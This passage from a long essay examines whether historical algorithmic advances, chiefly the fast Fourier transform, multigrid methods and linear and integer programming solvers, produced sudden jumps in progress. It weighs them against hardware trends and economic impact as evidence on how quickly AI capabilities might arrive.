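| Operations research | Speed doubled yearly on some planning problems; less consistent elsewhere | None in the doubling figure, which compares software on modern machines |
| Machine learning | Gains in accuracy shrinking, except on some vision tasks | No overall estimate |

Overall, Grace put the gains from algorithms at 50–100% of those from hardware. She also found that progress tended to be incremental, forming fairly smooth curves over years. If hundredfold jumps had been common in these fields, the curves should have been less smooth.

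Grace notes that the physics and planning examples had attracted attention because they improved quickly, and she trusts competitions more than collections of problems assembled afterwards. Her chapter on satisfiability uses both. The competition data show moderate gains, although the average saving on industrial and handcrafted problems is 19% a year in her detailed tables, above the range in her summary. The other collection, which one researcher picked to illustrate progress, includes a problem whose solving time fell from half an hour in 1994 to about a tenth of a second in 1996, on unspecified hardware. Both sets of results may be accurate, but only the competition data give an idea of what an ordinary user gained.

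The study came out in 2013, a year after deep learning's first great success in image recognition and before AlphaGo, so its figures for Go and machine learning are now dated. Its chess findings have held up better. The forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a test of Stockfish 8, a modern chess program rated around 3,400 under tournament conditions. With the computing power of a 1997 desktop computer, it rated about 3,000. By the post's estimate, it would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a processor that was on sale in 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. Ordinary computers were therefore fast enough to play at champion level years before there was software good enough to do it on them.

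The commenter feared that AI would be in this situation, with powerful hardware already available when someone finds the right algorithm. But chess software improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The largest jump was equal to four years, in 2008, when a strong new program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The association had switched to faster computers at the same time, so better software did not account for the whole jump.

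Chess ratings rise roughly with the logarithm of speed, but a hundredfold speed-up would still be visible on the Swedish list. Grace cites an estimate that a program needs six times the speed to look one move deeper, and an experiment from the 1970s in which each extra level added about 200 points to the ratings of moderately strong programs. On those figures, a hundredfold speed-up adds about 2.6 levels, or a little over 500 points, which is ten years of progress at the usual 50 points a year. Stronger programs gain less from each level. If doubling the speed adds 60 points, a rule of thumb among chess programmers that Grace also mentions, the speed-up adds about 400 points, or eight years of progress. Chess has little economic importance, but many capable people spent decades trying to improve these programs, and no single release on the Swedish list came close to a gain of that size.

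It is unclear whether progress in image recognition was continuous. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the annual ImageNet competition, where no earlier entry had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three, four or six years of progress, depending on whether the trend is in the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. All three are below the group's ten-year threshold. But the competition had only been running since 2010, so the earlier trend consists of two years of data, too little to show its shape. AlexNet also convinced much of the field to switch to deep learning, an effect that one year's error rate could not reflect.

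Go might have been more informative than either. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a particularly important case to check, after adjusting for hardware. Go, one of the examples Yudkowsky relies on, does not appear among the group's completed case studies.

### Jumps in technology as a whole

The chess and image studies are part of a much larger search for sudden technological progress. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might qualify, and by 2020 it had completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. It found ten events that clearly jumped ahead of a well-established trend by more than a century's progress, and 53 events with smaller or less certain jumps. The ten are the Pyramid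 of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and a high-temperature superconductor.

The absence of algorithms from this list does not show that jumps in algorithms are rare, because only two of the trends studied, chess and image recognition, were close to being trends in algorithms. For technology in general, AI Impacts found on average one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

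Sudden progress seems to become rarer as the measure gets closer to what buyers want. Jumps of at least ten years appeared in 13 of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships (81%), but in only 2 of the 6 trends in product performance, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day (33%). Jumps of at least a century appeared in 11 of the 16 feature trends and none of the 6 performance trends.

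Chance could explain part of the difference, because there are only six performance trends. If the type of measure made no difference, shuffling the labels would give those six two or fewer ten-year jumps about one time in 19, and no century-long jumps about one time in 160. These odds assume that the trends are independent, which they aren't, because AI Impacts often took several from one area. Nuclear weapons show the difference within a single technology. They were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram of explosive. AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak.

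### Why some curves have steps and others are smooth

Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in occasional jumps, while Grace found fairly smooth progress. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure. Sherry and Thompson record progress only when the growth rate of an algorithm's running time falls, so their curves have to be flat between discoveries. In those years programmers still rewrite slow routines, make better use of memory and add shortcuts for common cases, which raises the performance that Grace measures but leaves the growth rate unchanged.

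Averaging across problems smooths the curves further. In the satisfiability competitions, some problems could be solved in almost no time two years later, others took about as long as before, and a few took up to ten times longer. Gains were spread almost evenly between these extremes. Someone whose problem sped up the most may have seen a jump, even though average performance across all problems improved at a moderate rate.

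A third reason is that an algorithm is usually one component of a larger program. Suppose a routine accounts for a share *p* of a program's running time, and a new algorithm makes that routine *s* times faster. The whole program then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

a relation known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If the routine took 90% of the time, making it a thousand times faster speeds up the program by a factor of only 9.9. For the program to become a hundred times faster, the routine must have taken more than 99% of the time. A chess program splits its work between searching through moves and judging positions, and a delivery company's software depends on maps, loading plans and drivers as well as on route calculations.

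So an algorithmic improvement can be as large as Sherry and Thompson calculate and still make little difference to the software's users. Improvements are most likely to matter economically where one well-defined calculation took nearly all the computing time and someone was already spending heavily on it.

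## The fast Fourier transform and multigrid methods tested

In the early 1960s, laboratories used a great deal of computer time on a well-defined calculation, the Fourier transform. In 1965 James Cooley of IBM and John Tukey of Princeton University and Bell Labs published a much faster method, now known as the fast Fourier transform (FFT). The FFT is probably the strongest candidate for the example Christiano asked for. It moved a common calculation to a better complexity class, it ran on existing computers, and almost every phone now uses it. Multigrid methods, a family of techniques for solving the equations of physics, also made the computing time for a widespread calculation grow more slowly with the size of the problem, though this improvement came more gradually.

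### What a Fourier transform computes

Any list of regular measurements, such as the height of a sound wave every millisecond, equals a sum of simple waves of different frequencies. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. A seismologist can apply it to ground movements after an earthquake to find the frequencies at which the earth is ringing. A sound engineer can use it to find the frequency of a hum in a recording, delete it and transform the rest back into sound.

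Call the measurements *x*(0), *x*(1) and so on up to *x*(*N* − 1). The transform turns them into *N* new numbers, one for each frequency *j*:

*X*(*j*) = *x*(0) + *x*(1)·*w*^*j* + *x*(2)·*w*^(2*j*) + … + *x*(*N* − 1)·*w*^((*N* − 1)*j*)

Here *w* is a complex number that represents a rotation by 1/*N* of a full turn, so *w*^*N* = 1. Its powers contain the sines and cosines of the waves. Each of the *N* outputs combines all *N* measurements, which takes about *N* multiplications and additions, so the direct method needs about *N*² steps, or roughly a million for 1,024 measurements.

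### How the fast method works

The FFT saves work by splitting the measurements into those in even positions and those in odd positions. The even ones contribute *x*(0) + *x*(2)·*w*^(2*j*) + *x*(4)·*w*^(4*j*) and so on. Since *w*² is a rotation through one (*N*/2)th of a turn, this is itself a Fourier transform, of half the length. Call its result *E*(*j*). The odd ones give another half-length transform, *O*(*j*), multiplied by an extra *w*^*j* because each odd position is one place later than an even one. So

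*X*(*j*) = *E*(*j*) + *w*^*j*·*O*(*j*).

A half-length transform has only *N*/2 different outputs, after which the values repeat, so *E* and *O* are the same at frequency *j* + *N*/2 as at *j*. The factor *w*^(*j* + *N*/2) is half a turn further round than *w*^*j*, which only changes its sign. That gives the other half of the answers almost free:

*X*(*j* + *N*/2) = *E*(*j*) − *w*^*j*·*O*(*j*).

Two half-length transforms by the direct method take 2 × (*N*/2)² = *N*²/2 steps, and combining them takes about *N* more, so one split nearly halves the work. Each half-length transform can be split in the same way, and so can the quarters, until only single measurements are left. If *N* is a power of two, there are log₂ *N* rounds of combining, each taking about *N* steps, for a total of *N* log₂ *N*. Eight measurements take three rounds and 24 steps, compared with 64 steps by the direct method.

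| Measurements (*N*) | Direct method (*N*²) | FFT (*N* log₂ *N*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 384 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 10,240 | 102 |
| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 22,528 | 186 |
| 8,192 | 67 million | 106,496 | 630 |

Cooley and Tukey derive a more general version in *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series*. If *N* is the product of two whole numbers *a* and *b*, splitting the transform takes *N*(*a* + *b*) steps, and factoring *a* or *b* allows further splits. Splitting by threes is slightly more efficient in theory than splitting by twos, but twos and fours suit binary computers better. Their method also writes each round's results over the previous ones, so it needs only enough memory to hold the data, which was important on a 1960s machine.

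The FFT's measured running times grow as the theory predicts. Cooley, Lewis and Welch (1969), in *The Fast Fourier Transform and Its Applications*, give timings on an IBM 7094, a large scientific computer. Increasing the number of points from 512 to 8,192 made the FFT take 22 times as long, close to the 23 times that *N* log₂ *N* implies. The same increase would have made the direct method take 256 times as long.

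### How much faster it was in practice

Lee Alsop, an IBM geophysicist, ran an early test of the FFT on 2,048 readings of a large earthquake off Alaska. Cooley and colleagues report that a conventional program took 1,567.8 seconds to find the strength of each frequency, while the FFT took 2.4 seconds. IBM described the result in full-page advertisements in *Scientific American* and elsewhere.

That is a 650-fold gain, more than three times what the step count predicts for 2,048 points, so the old program must have been slow for other reasons too. According to IBM Research's *The fast Fourier transform, how and why it works*, conventional procedures needed around half an hour for 8,192 samples on a 7094, and the FFT about five seconds. A method that takes *N*² steps should process a quarter as many samples in a sixteenth of the time, so 2,048 samples should have taken just under two minutes,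 but Alsop's old program took 26. Had he started from the faster conventional program, his gain would have been about 47-fold, or about 106-fold if he had also used the five-second FFT program and its running time scales down as expected.

Many users also had shortcuts. Sine and cosine values repeat, so several measurements are multiplied by the same value and can be added together first. Textbooks for people with desk calculators explained how to save a factor of 4, 8 or more this way, and programmers copied these methods when electronic computers arrived. The better of the two old programs may have used them. Dividing the theoretical ratio of 186 by 4 or 8 leaves a gain of 23 to 47 for Alsop's 2,048 points.

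Other users avoided long transforms. In 1953 Cooley had programmed a method for Tukey that later became very popular as the Blackman–Tukey method. It compares a record with copies of itself shifted by one place, two places, and so on up to a maximum number of shifts, or lags. A short transform of these comparisons gives a smoothed estimate of the strength of each frequency. In *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (1987), Cooley remarks that he and Tukey had worked together twice, first on avoiding large Fourier transforms because they took so much computation, and then on reducing that computation.

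The FFT can also speed up the comparisons, but Cooley and colleagues' table of operation counts shows that the gain depends on how many lags the user wants. With 32 lags, the FFT gives no real gain at any record length and is slower on very long records. With 256 lags and a record of about 1,800 points, it is 6 times faster. Computing every lag of a 2,048-point record is 14 times faster with the FFT, and the largest speed-up in the table is a factor of 41.

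Even for the problem that led people to program it, finding the arrangement of atomic spins in a three-dimensional crystal, the FFT was only a modest improvement on existing methods. A direct transform of a cube with 16 points along each side, or 4,096 points in all, takes nearly 17 million steps. Working along one axis at a time, as crystallographers had done since the 1930s, takes about 197,000. The FFT takes about 49,000, so it is only four times faster than the crystallographers' method.

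So the speed-up was a hundredfold only for people who needed every frequency from a record of a few thousand points and had been using a plain program. People who already had good shortcuts gained perhaps 20-fold to 50-fold at that size, and people who were content with a smoothed result gained much less. This may understate the FFT's benefit, because many in the last group accepted smoothing only because anything else took too much computing. Alsop was looking for sharp peaks, which smoothing would have blurred.

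### A method that people kept discovering

Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the essentials of the FFT around 1805 to calculate the orbits of asteroids from equally spaced observations. Rockmore (2000) suggests in *The FFT* that the prospect of a huge hand calculation motivated him. But Gauss wrote in Latin, and the text was not published until 1866, after his death. When somebody finally gave Cooley the reference, he could follow the formulas but couldn't read the Latin.

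Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos came even closer in 1942, when they published the even-and-odd split with hand-calculation times of 10 minutes for 8 coefficients and 140 minutes for 64. If the time had grown as *N*², the longer calculation would have taken over ten hours. Yet they wrote only that one could apply the reduction "twice or three times" if desired. They used it partly to check accuracy, and with 64 numbers on a desk calculator they had little reason to think about 8,000. They also published in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, which few specialists in numerical methods read.

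In 1958 the British statistician I. J. Good published a related method that works only when the factors of *N* have no common divisor. That rules out splitting 1,024 into ten twos, so the factors can't all be small and the saving is usually less. Cooley's thesis supervisor at Columbia University, the physicist Llewellyn Thomas, had used much the same idea on punched-card machines in 1948, after looking up a method in a library book, but he didn't publish it until 1963.

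The 1965 version spread mainly because of Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who also advised the US government. At a meeting of the President's science advisers, he saw Tukey's notes on splitting up a Fourier transform and realised how useful the method would be. He took the idea to IBM's computing centre, where Cooley had just started work, and asked for a program. He told Cooley it was for the crystal problem, but Cooley later found out that Garwin cared much more about hearing submarines at long range and detecting Soviet nuclear tests from their seismic waves, since the Soviet Union would not allow inspections.

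Cooley did not think the job was very important and put his own research first until Garwin's phone calls, some of them to Cooley's manager, persuaded him to finish it. Garwin then told everyone he knew about the program. In his memoir *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, he calls himself the midwife to the introduction of the FFT. A patent lawyer who had attended a mathematics seminar suggested that IBM might patent the algorithm, but the company decided to put it in the public domain. Cooley and Tukey submitted their paper in August 1964, and it was published in April 1965. In 1967 and 1968, workshops at a mansion north of New York introduced the method to oceanographers, statisticians and heart surgeons.

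This history supports both sides. For about twelve years, scientists with fast electronic computers used a method that took *N*² steps even though a better one had already been published. This is close to what the LessWrong commenter feared. Cooley and colleagues thought other old methods might also be worth another look whenever computers change radically.

But once long transforms became worth doing, several people found fast ways to do them. Philip Rudnick, an oceanographer in San Diego, had already programmed Danielson and Lanczos's method when he read the 1965 paper, but hadn't published because he only wanted to analyse his data. Lloyd Welch at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory independently devised an FFT at almost the same time because somebody there needed one. Without Garwin, the method would probably have become common a few years later than it did.

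### When the money came

The scorecard's threshold is about $1 billion a year in today's money within four years of the first working version. For the FFT, that means roughly $110 million a year by the late 1960s, in the money of the time. Cooley and colleagues say that programs had been using hundreds of hours of computer time on slow transforms. IBM rented out the 7090, slightly older than the 7094, for about $64,000 a month. To save $110 million a year in computer time alone, the FFT would have had to replace around 140 of these machines running nothing but Fourier transforms. That seems unlikely, though much of the benefit lay in calculations nobody had attempted before.

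Oil exploration is the best place to look for early revenue from the FFT. Seismic crews set off explosions and record the echoes from layers of rock, which produces long lists of measurements that need cleaning up. But the industry began moving to digital processing before the FFT appeared. Geophysical Service Inc., a subsidiary of Texas Instruments, was recording and processing echoes digitally in the early 1960s, using filters that grew out of research at MIT in the 1950s. These filters combined each measurement with a few dozen of its neighbours. The arithmetic is much like that of lagged products, which the FFT speeds up by at most a factor of two at 64 lags. Fourier transforms became more central to the business after 1978, when Robert Stolt of the oil company Conoco published a method that uses them to turn echoes into a picture of the rock.

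The FFT took longer to reach medicine. IBM Research's *From Representation to Revolution* lists CT and MRI scans among its uses. The first CT scanner, installed in a London hospital in 1971, reconstructed its images by a different method. MRI relies on Fourier transforms, but hospitals only began buying the machines in the early 1980s. For an MRI image of 256 by 256 points, the FFT is about 32 times faster than direct transforms along the rows and columns. It made scanners cheaper and more convenient, but by then computers were fast enough that a slower method might have been tolerable.

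Signal processing had the most enthusiastic early users. Thomas Stockham and his colleagues at MIT had digital methods for processing speech, music and images, but the main obstacle to using them had been the amount of computing they required. He excitedly phoned Cooley, and later demonstrated how he had cleaned up old recordings of the tenor Enrico Caruso. Stockham did not start Soundstream, one of the first digital recording companies, until 1975. Makers of laboratory instruments moved faster, and by about 1970 chemists could buy spectrometers with a small computer that ran the FFT. These were successful products in small markets. *The Story of the Fast Fourier Transform*, a short online history, mentions that one instrument company, Federal Scientific, used the FFT to examine the gap in President Nixon's tapes.

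Today the FFT's contribution must be worth far more than $1 billion a year, since wifi and mobile networks depend on it, and related transforms are used in audio compression. But that value took decades to build up and also needed cheap chips, fast analogue-to-digital converters, and new communication standards. The main uncertainty about the FFT's early value is whether it greatly improved the detection of submarines or nuclear tests in the 1960s. If it did, it may have been worth a lot to governments without producing any revenue.

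The case that the FFT made a new activity possible is stronger. Janine Connes, a French scientist, wanted to transform measurements of infrared light from the planets, with about 512,000 points in a single record. At the speed of the better conventional program on a 7094, a direct transform would have taken nearly three months. The FFT needed about eight minutes of arithmetic, plus the time to move data to and from magnetic storage, because the record didn't fit in memory. Cooley puts the speed-up at a factor of about 12,800. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have taken 27 years to match that. Connes and her colleagues published an atlas of the infrared spectrum of Venus in 1969.

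### Multigrid methods

Suppose an engineer knows the temperature along the edges of a metal plate and wants the steady temperature everywhere inside. A computer can represent the plate as a grid of points, where the steady temperature at each point inside is the average of the temperatures at its four neighbours. This gives one equation per point. Similar equations describe electric fields, air flow and oil reservoirs.

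The simplest method, relaxation, starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each value with the average of its neighbours. It quickly smooths out errors that vary sharply from point to point. Broad errors, such as one side of the plate being too warm, fade slowly because information travels only one point per sweep. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, it takes about 4,700 sweeps to reduce the broadest error tenfold.

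Multigrid methods remove the broad errors on a coarser grid. After a few sweeps on the fine grid, the program calculates how far the current values are from satisfying the equations. It passes this mismatch to a grid with half as many points in each direction, where the remaining error varies more sharply from point to point and each sweep takes a quarter of the work. It repeats this on ever coarser grids until the problem is tiny. Then it works back up, using each coarse answer to correct the next finer grid and running a few more sweeps there. The total work is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … times the work on the finest grid, a sum that never exceeds 4/3. One such cycle typically reduces all errors about tenfold and takes as much work as five or six ordinary sweeps, whatever the size of the grid. The work needed for a solution is therefore nearly proportional to the number of unknowns.

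That is about 850 times faster than simple relaxation on the 100-by-100 grid. But engineers had known a better method, over-relaxation, since 1950. It moves each value somewhat past the average of its neighbours, and with the right overshoot it needs only about 37 sweeps for the same tenfold reduction. Multigrid is about seven times faster than over-relaxation on that grid and about 70 times faster on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, which was too large for most users in the 1970s. By 1965 Roger Hockney, whom IBM later hired, had also developed a fast method for simple shapes, which combined a form of the FFT with another shortcut to solve this kind of equation in about *N* log *N* steps.

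The gain also came in stages. Radii Fedorenko described the idea in Moscow in the early 1960s, and Nikolai Bakhvalov extended the theory a few years later, but few engineers used it. In the 1970s Achi Brandt in Israel showed that multigrid could be very efficient in practice. Over the following decade, aerodynamicists adapted it to air flow around wings, but the gains were smaller than on the heat problem because shock waves and thin layers of slow air interfered with the smoothing. Algebraic multigrid, developed in the 1980s, extended the method to irregular meshes, which have no obvious coarse version, by building the coarser problems from the equations themselves. Commercial flow-simulation packages made multigrid a standard option in the 1990s, about thirty years after Fedorenko's work.

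### The scorecard for both

The trend figures below assume, as before, that hardware improves by 40% a year.

| Criterion | FFT | Multigrid |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Pass: *N*² to *N* log *N*, confirmed by timings | Pass: close to proportional to the number of unknowns |
| Speed-up | Unclear: about 20- to 100-fold for full transforms of 2,048 points, much less for smoothed spectra | Fail: about 7-fold on a 100-by-100 grid |
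| Single advance | Pass: one idea and Cooley's program | Fail: several methods over three decades |
| Trend | Probably pass for full transforms: 9 to 14 years | Fail: about 6 years |
| Economic impact | Probably fail: very large, but mostly decades later; early military value unclear | Fail: industry took it up slowly |
| Viability (weaker) | Pass: Connes's spectra, about 27 years early | Unclear: it allowed finer grids, but engineers already did such simulations |

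The best argument for counting the FFT as the missing example is that its weak results come from testing it on problems shaped by the old method's limits. Long transforms took too much computing time, so people kept their records short and settled for smoothed spectra. As soon as the FFT made long transforms practical, Alsop and Connes ran ones that showed speed-ups of hundreds or thousands of times. The algorithm fitted on a page, could be copied for free and ran at full speed on existing machines. Its economic value was eventually enormous, and Christiano's original request set no deadline for the impact.

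However, hardly anyone outside a laboratory would have noticed a jump in 1965. The industry with the most money at stake already had methods that suited its data, and the largest uses of the FFT needed equipment that did not yet exist. A rival could have found the same algorithm within a few years, as several people did. Christiano was asking about events that could upset a forecast of gradual economic change, and nothing in the economic record of the late 1960s suggests that the FFT was such an event.

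The second argument is stronger on the question Christiano asked. But the FFT comes close to qualifying, and it would count as an example if a 50-fold gain were enough and the economic value could take twenty or thirty years to appear.

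## Linear, integer and logic solvers tested

Airlines, oil refineries and power grids use programs called solvers to pick the cheapest or most profitable of an enormous number of possible plans. A plan that is 1% better can be worth millions of dollars a year, so a sudden improvement in solvers could have had the quick economic effect that the FFT lacked in the 1960s. Linear solvers handle quantities that can take any value, such as barrels of oil, and integer solvers handle decisions that come in whole units, such as which aircraft flies which route. Logic solvers look for a combination of true and false statements that satisfies a set of rules, and chip designers use them to search for errors.

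### Linear programming and the simplex method

Suppose a workshop makes tables and cabinets. A table earns $50 and takes 6 hours of work and 1 sheet of plywood. A cabinet earns $40 and takes 4 hours and 2 sheets. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. If it makes *x* tables and *y* cabinets, it wants to maximise

50*x* + 40*y*, subject to 6*x* + 4*y* ≤ 24 and *x* + 2*y* ≤ 6,

where neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. This is a linear program, because the profit and both limits are simple weighted sums. The unknowns are its variables and the limits are its constraints.

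The possible plans fill a four-sided area on a graph. Its corners are making nothing; 4 tables, which earn $200; 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, which earn $210; and 3 cabinets, which earn $120. If a linear program like this one has a best plan, at least one corner is as good as any other point. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 while working for the US Air Force, therefore checks only corners. It starts at one, moves along an edge to a better neighbour, and stops when no neighbour is better. Here it goes from nothing to 4 tables, and then to 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets.

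With thousands of variables, the number of corners is astronomical. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs with *n* variables on which Dantzig's method visits all 2^*n* corners. On real problems, though, the number of steps usually grows roughly in line with the number of constraints. The bad cases need finely balanced coefficients, which real data hardly ever have. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) credits mathematicians in the early 1980s with showing that the average number of steps grows only polynomially under certain assumptions about the data.

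A better worst-case guarantee for linear programming helped users little. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, which moved the problem to a better complexity class. But no implementation has performed satisfactorily in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), and people kept using the simplex method.

### Thirteen years to a commercial product

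The first serious test of the simplex method, in 1947, was to find the cheapest diet that met a person's nutritional needs. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) says the problem had 9 constraints and 77 variables, one for each food, and took 120 person-days to solve by hand. (An earlier article by Bixby says 21 constraints, but George Stigler, the economist who posed the problem, listed nine nutrients.) Stigler had already used trial and judgement to find a diet costing $39.93 a year, and the simplex method reduced this to $39.69.

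The method became useful on computers only gradually. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby 2012) describes the early programs that Dantzig and William Orchard-Hays developed at the RAND Corporation. The first ran on a machine programmed by wiring boards, and it repeated so much work at each step that the result appalled Dantzig. A better way of organising the arithmetic made the program usable. In 1953 the improved version solved a diet problem with 26 constraints in about eight hours, much of which the operators spent feeding in cards. The limit rose to 101 constraints on an IBM 701 in 1954–55 and to 1,024 on an IBM 7090 in the early 1960s.

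Linear programming became commercially viable around 1960, mainly in the oil industry, thirteen years after Dantzig invented it and nine years after the first computer code for it. Oil companies had time to learn the method while computers improved, so its benefits to them, however large, did not arrive suddenly.

### Karmarkar's algorithm

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a method that passes through the interior of the area of possible plans instead of moving round its edge. Each step takes a lot of computation because it involves solving a large system of equations, but interior-point methods typically need only a few dozen steps, even on very large problems. Karmarkar's method has a polynomial worst case, as the ellipsoid method does, but it was also practical. Karmarkar reported that it ran about fifty times faster than the simplex method, and the news made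 the front page of the *New York Times*.

Outsiders could not check the claim at first because AT&T kept the details of the program secret. The company later sold the program and a computer together as a system called KORBX, for $8.9 million. Bixby calls KORBX a "largely unsuccessful" attempt to exploit the breakthrough commercially.

Other researchers soon noticed a connection between Karmarkar's method and barrier methods from the 1960s, which add a penalty that grows without limit as a plan approaches any constraint. They combined the two into a family of interior-point methods that worked better than Karmarkar's. OB1, the leading program of this kind, became generally available around 1991.

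By then simplex programs had improved as well, partly because Karmarkar's work had revived interest in them. CPLEX, a commercial solver that Bixby developed, came out in 1988 with a much faster simplex code, and its developers later added interior-point methods. In his 2015 slides, Bixby says that the new interior-point methods "completely reset the bar" but that simplex algorithms "unexpectedly kept pace". Solver companies have sold both ever since, because which is faster depends on the problem. Interior-point methods are more and more often faster on large linear programs solved from scratch, but users often want an answer at a corner, which takes a final round of simplex calculation.

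So the fifty-fold advantage did not hold in general. It may have been real on some problems in 1984, when the competing simplex codes had improved little in ten years. Within about seven years, users could get much of the benefit from either method.

### A thousandfold gain from an old algorithm

The improvement in simplex codes is more striking than Karmarkar's claim. In 2002 Bixby began a test using a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. He ran three versions of CPLEX on the same type of processor, a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, so the differences come from software alone.

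| Version | Time | Speed-up since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | – |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480-fold |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500-fold |

The software became 2.0 times faster each year from 1988 to 1997 and 2.1 times faster each year from 1997 to 2003. All three versions used Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm. The improvements were in how the programs chose the next corner and, above all, in how they did the arithmetic. Each constraint in a large model involves only a few variables, so nearly all the coefficients are zero. A program that skips the zeros saves more work on larger models.

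This one model is probably the source of the 43,000-fold figure in the 2010 White House advisers' report, whose narrow evidence Sherry and Thompson criticised. The figure is a poor guide to what users gained, because nobody in 1988 would have tried to solve the production model. It has about 90 times as many constraints as a model with 4,420 that an airline considered "unsolvable" in the mid-1980s. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which CPLEX became 2.3 times faster between 1997 and 2001 on an average of 677 models, but more than 20 times faster on those with over 500,000 constraints.

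Bixby estimates that, across a broader set of models, algorithms brought a 3,300-fold speed-up from 1988 to 2004, while hardware brought a 1,600-fold one. The algorithmic gain averages 66% a year, or a hundredfold in about nine years. It meets the speed-up criterion only if sixteen years of separate improvements count as a single advance.

Even so, the gain is some evidence against Christiano's view that large improvements become unlikely once many people have searched an area. By the mid-1980s, linear programming had had paying customers for twenty-five years, and people in the field thought the software could hardly be improved further. It later became more than a thousand times faster. But the improvement took many people many years, as Christiano would expect, and according to Bixby it largely stopped after 2004.

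### Whole numbers

The best plan for the workshop included 1.5 cabinets. If the workshop can sell only whole tables and cabinets, the problem becomes an integer program, which is much harder to solve. Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 cabinet earns $190, and rounding up breaks both limits. The best whole-number plan is 4 tables and no cabinets, which earns $200.

Branch and bound finds this plan by dividing the problem. Since 1.5 cabinets is impossible, the workshop must make either at most 1 or at least 2. The solver treats each case as a new linear program. With at least 2 cabinets, the best plan is 2 of each, which earns $180. With at most 1, the best is 3⅓ tables and 1 cabinet, for about $207, so the solver divides this case again. Allowing at most 3 tables gives $190, and requiring at least 4 gives $200. No case remains that could earn more, so the $200 plan is the best. In a large problem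 the cases can multiply exponentially, but the solver can discard a whole branch as soon as the best plan in its linear program earns less than the best whole-number plan found so far.

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out fractional plans without losing any whole-number ones. Adding the workshop's limit on hours to twice its limit on plywood gives 8*x* + 8*y* ≤ 36, so *x* + *y* is at most 4.5. Since *x* and *y* must be whole numbers, their sum is at most 4. With that constraint included, the linear program gives 4 tables and no cabinets, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

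Presolve simplifies a problem before the search begins. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 51 variables on which branch and bound had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million cases. The cause was constraints like 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 1, where *x* and *y* are whole numbers of any size, positive or negative. The search never ends because it keeps finding fractional answers with ever larger values of *x* and *y*. Dividing by 2 and rounding the right-hand side down gives *x* + *y* ≤ 0, which removes the difficulty.

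Commercial integer solvers date from the mid-1960s. Early users included British Petroleum, for refinery investments, and Britain's National Coal Board, for choosing which mines to close. Better programs followed in the 1970s, but their basic methods hardly changed for over twenty years.

### CPLEX 6.5

In 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11 (2007), on identical machines, using 1,892 integer models from industry and research. He stopped any run after 30,000 seconds (just over eight hours). For each pair of consecutive versions, he averaged the speed-up over the models that at least one of the two had solved. He later added figures for Gurobi, a newer solver from a company he co-founded. The first version of Gurobi was about as fast as CPLEX 11.

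| Release | Average gain over the release before |
|---|---|
| CPLEX 2.1 | 3.1-fold |
| CPLEX 3.0 (1994) | Nearly 5.5-fold |
| CPLEX 6.0 | Little or none |
| CPLEX 6.5 (1998) | Over 10-fold |
| The other seven, up to CPLEX 11 (2007) | About 2-fold each, calculated from the total |
| Gurobi 2.0 to 6.5 (2009–2015) | 2.4, 2.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.4-fold |

The gain in CPLEX 3.0 came from a mature version of the dual simplex algorithm, a variant suited to re-solving a linear program after adding a constraint, which branch and bound does constantly. Before CPLEX 6.5, commercial software included almost none of the theory that researchers had spent thirty years developing for integer programs. The CPLEX developers set out to include as much of it as they could, adding many kinds of cutting plane, a long list of presolve tricks and a dozen quick methods for finding a good first plan.

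Bixby thinks any leading researcher asked beforehand would have called such a result impossible. Arguably for the first time, a non-expert could give a solver a difficult real-world integer program, use the default settings, and have a good chance of getting an answer.

This resembles what the LessWrong commenter feared, because better methods had been in the literature for years while customers paid for slower ones. Ralph Gomory published the most important cutting planes around 1960. Huang and colleagues report that when researchers later switched off one kind of cut at a time, removing Gomory's hurt performance the most. In 1983 and 1987, academics added cutting planes and presolve to commercial solvers and solved real problems that had seemed hopeless, but the companies still did not change their products' basic methods. By 1994, according to *The Age of Optimization*, such techniques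 had made branch and bound at least ten times faster. The jump in 1998 therefore mainly surprised people who relied on commercial products.

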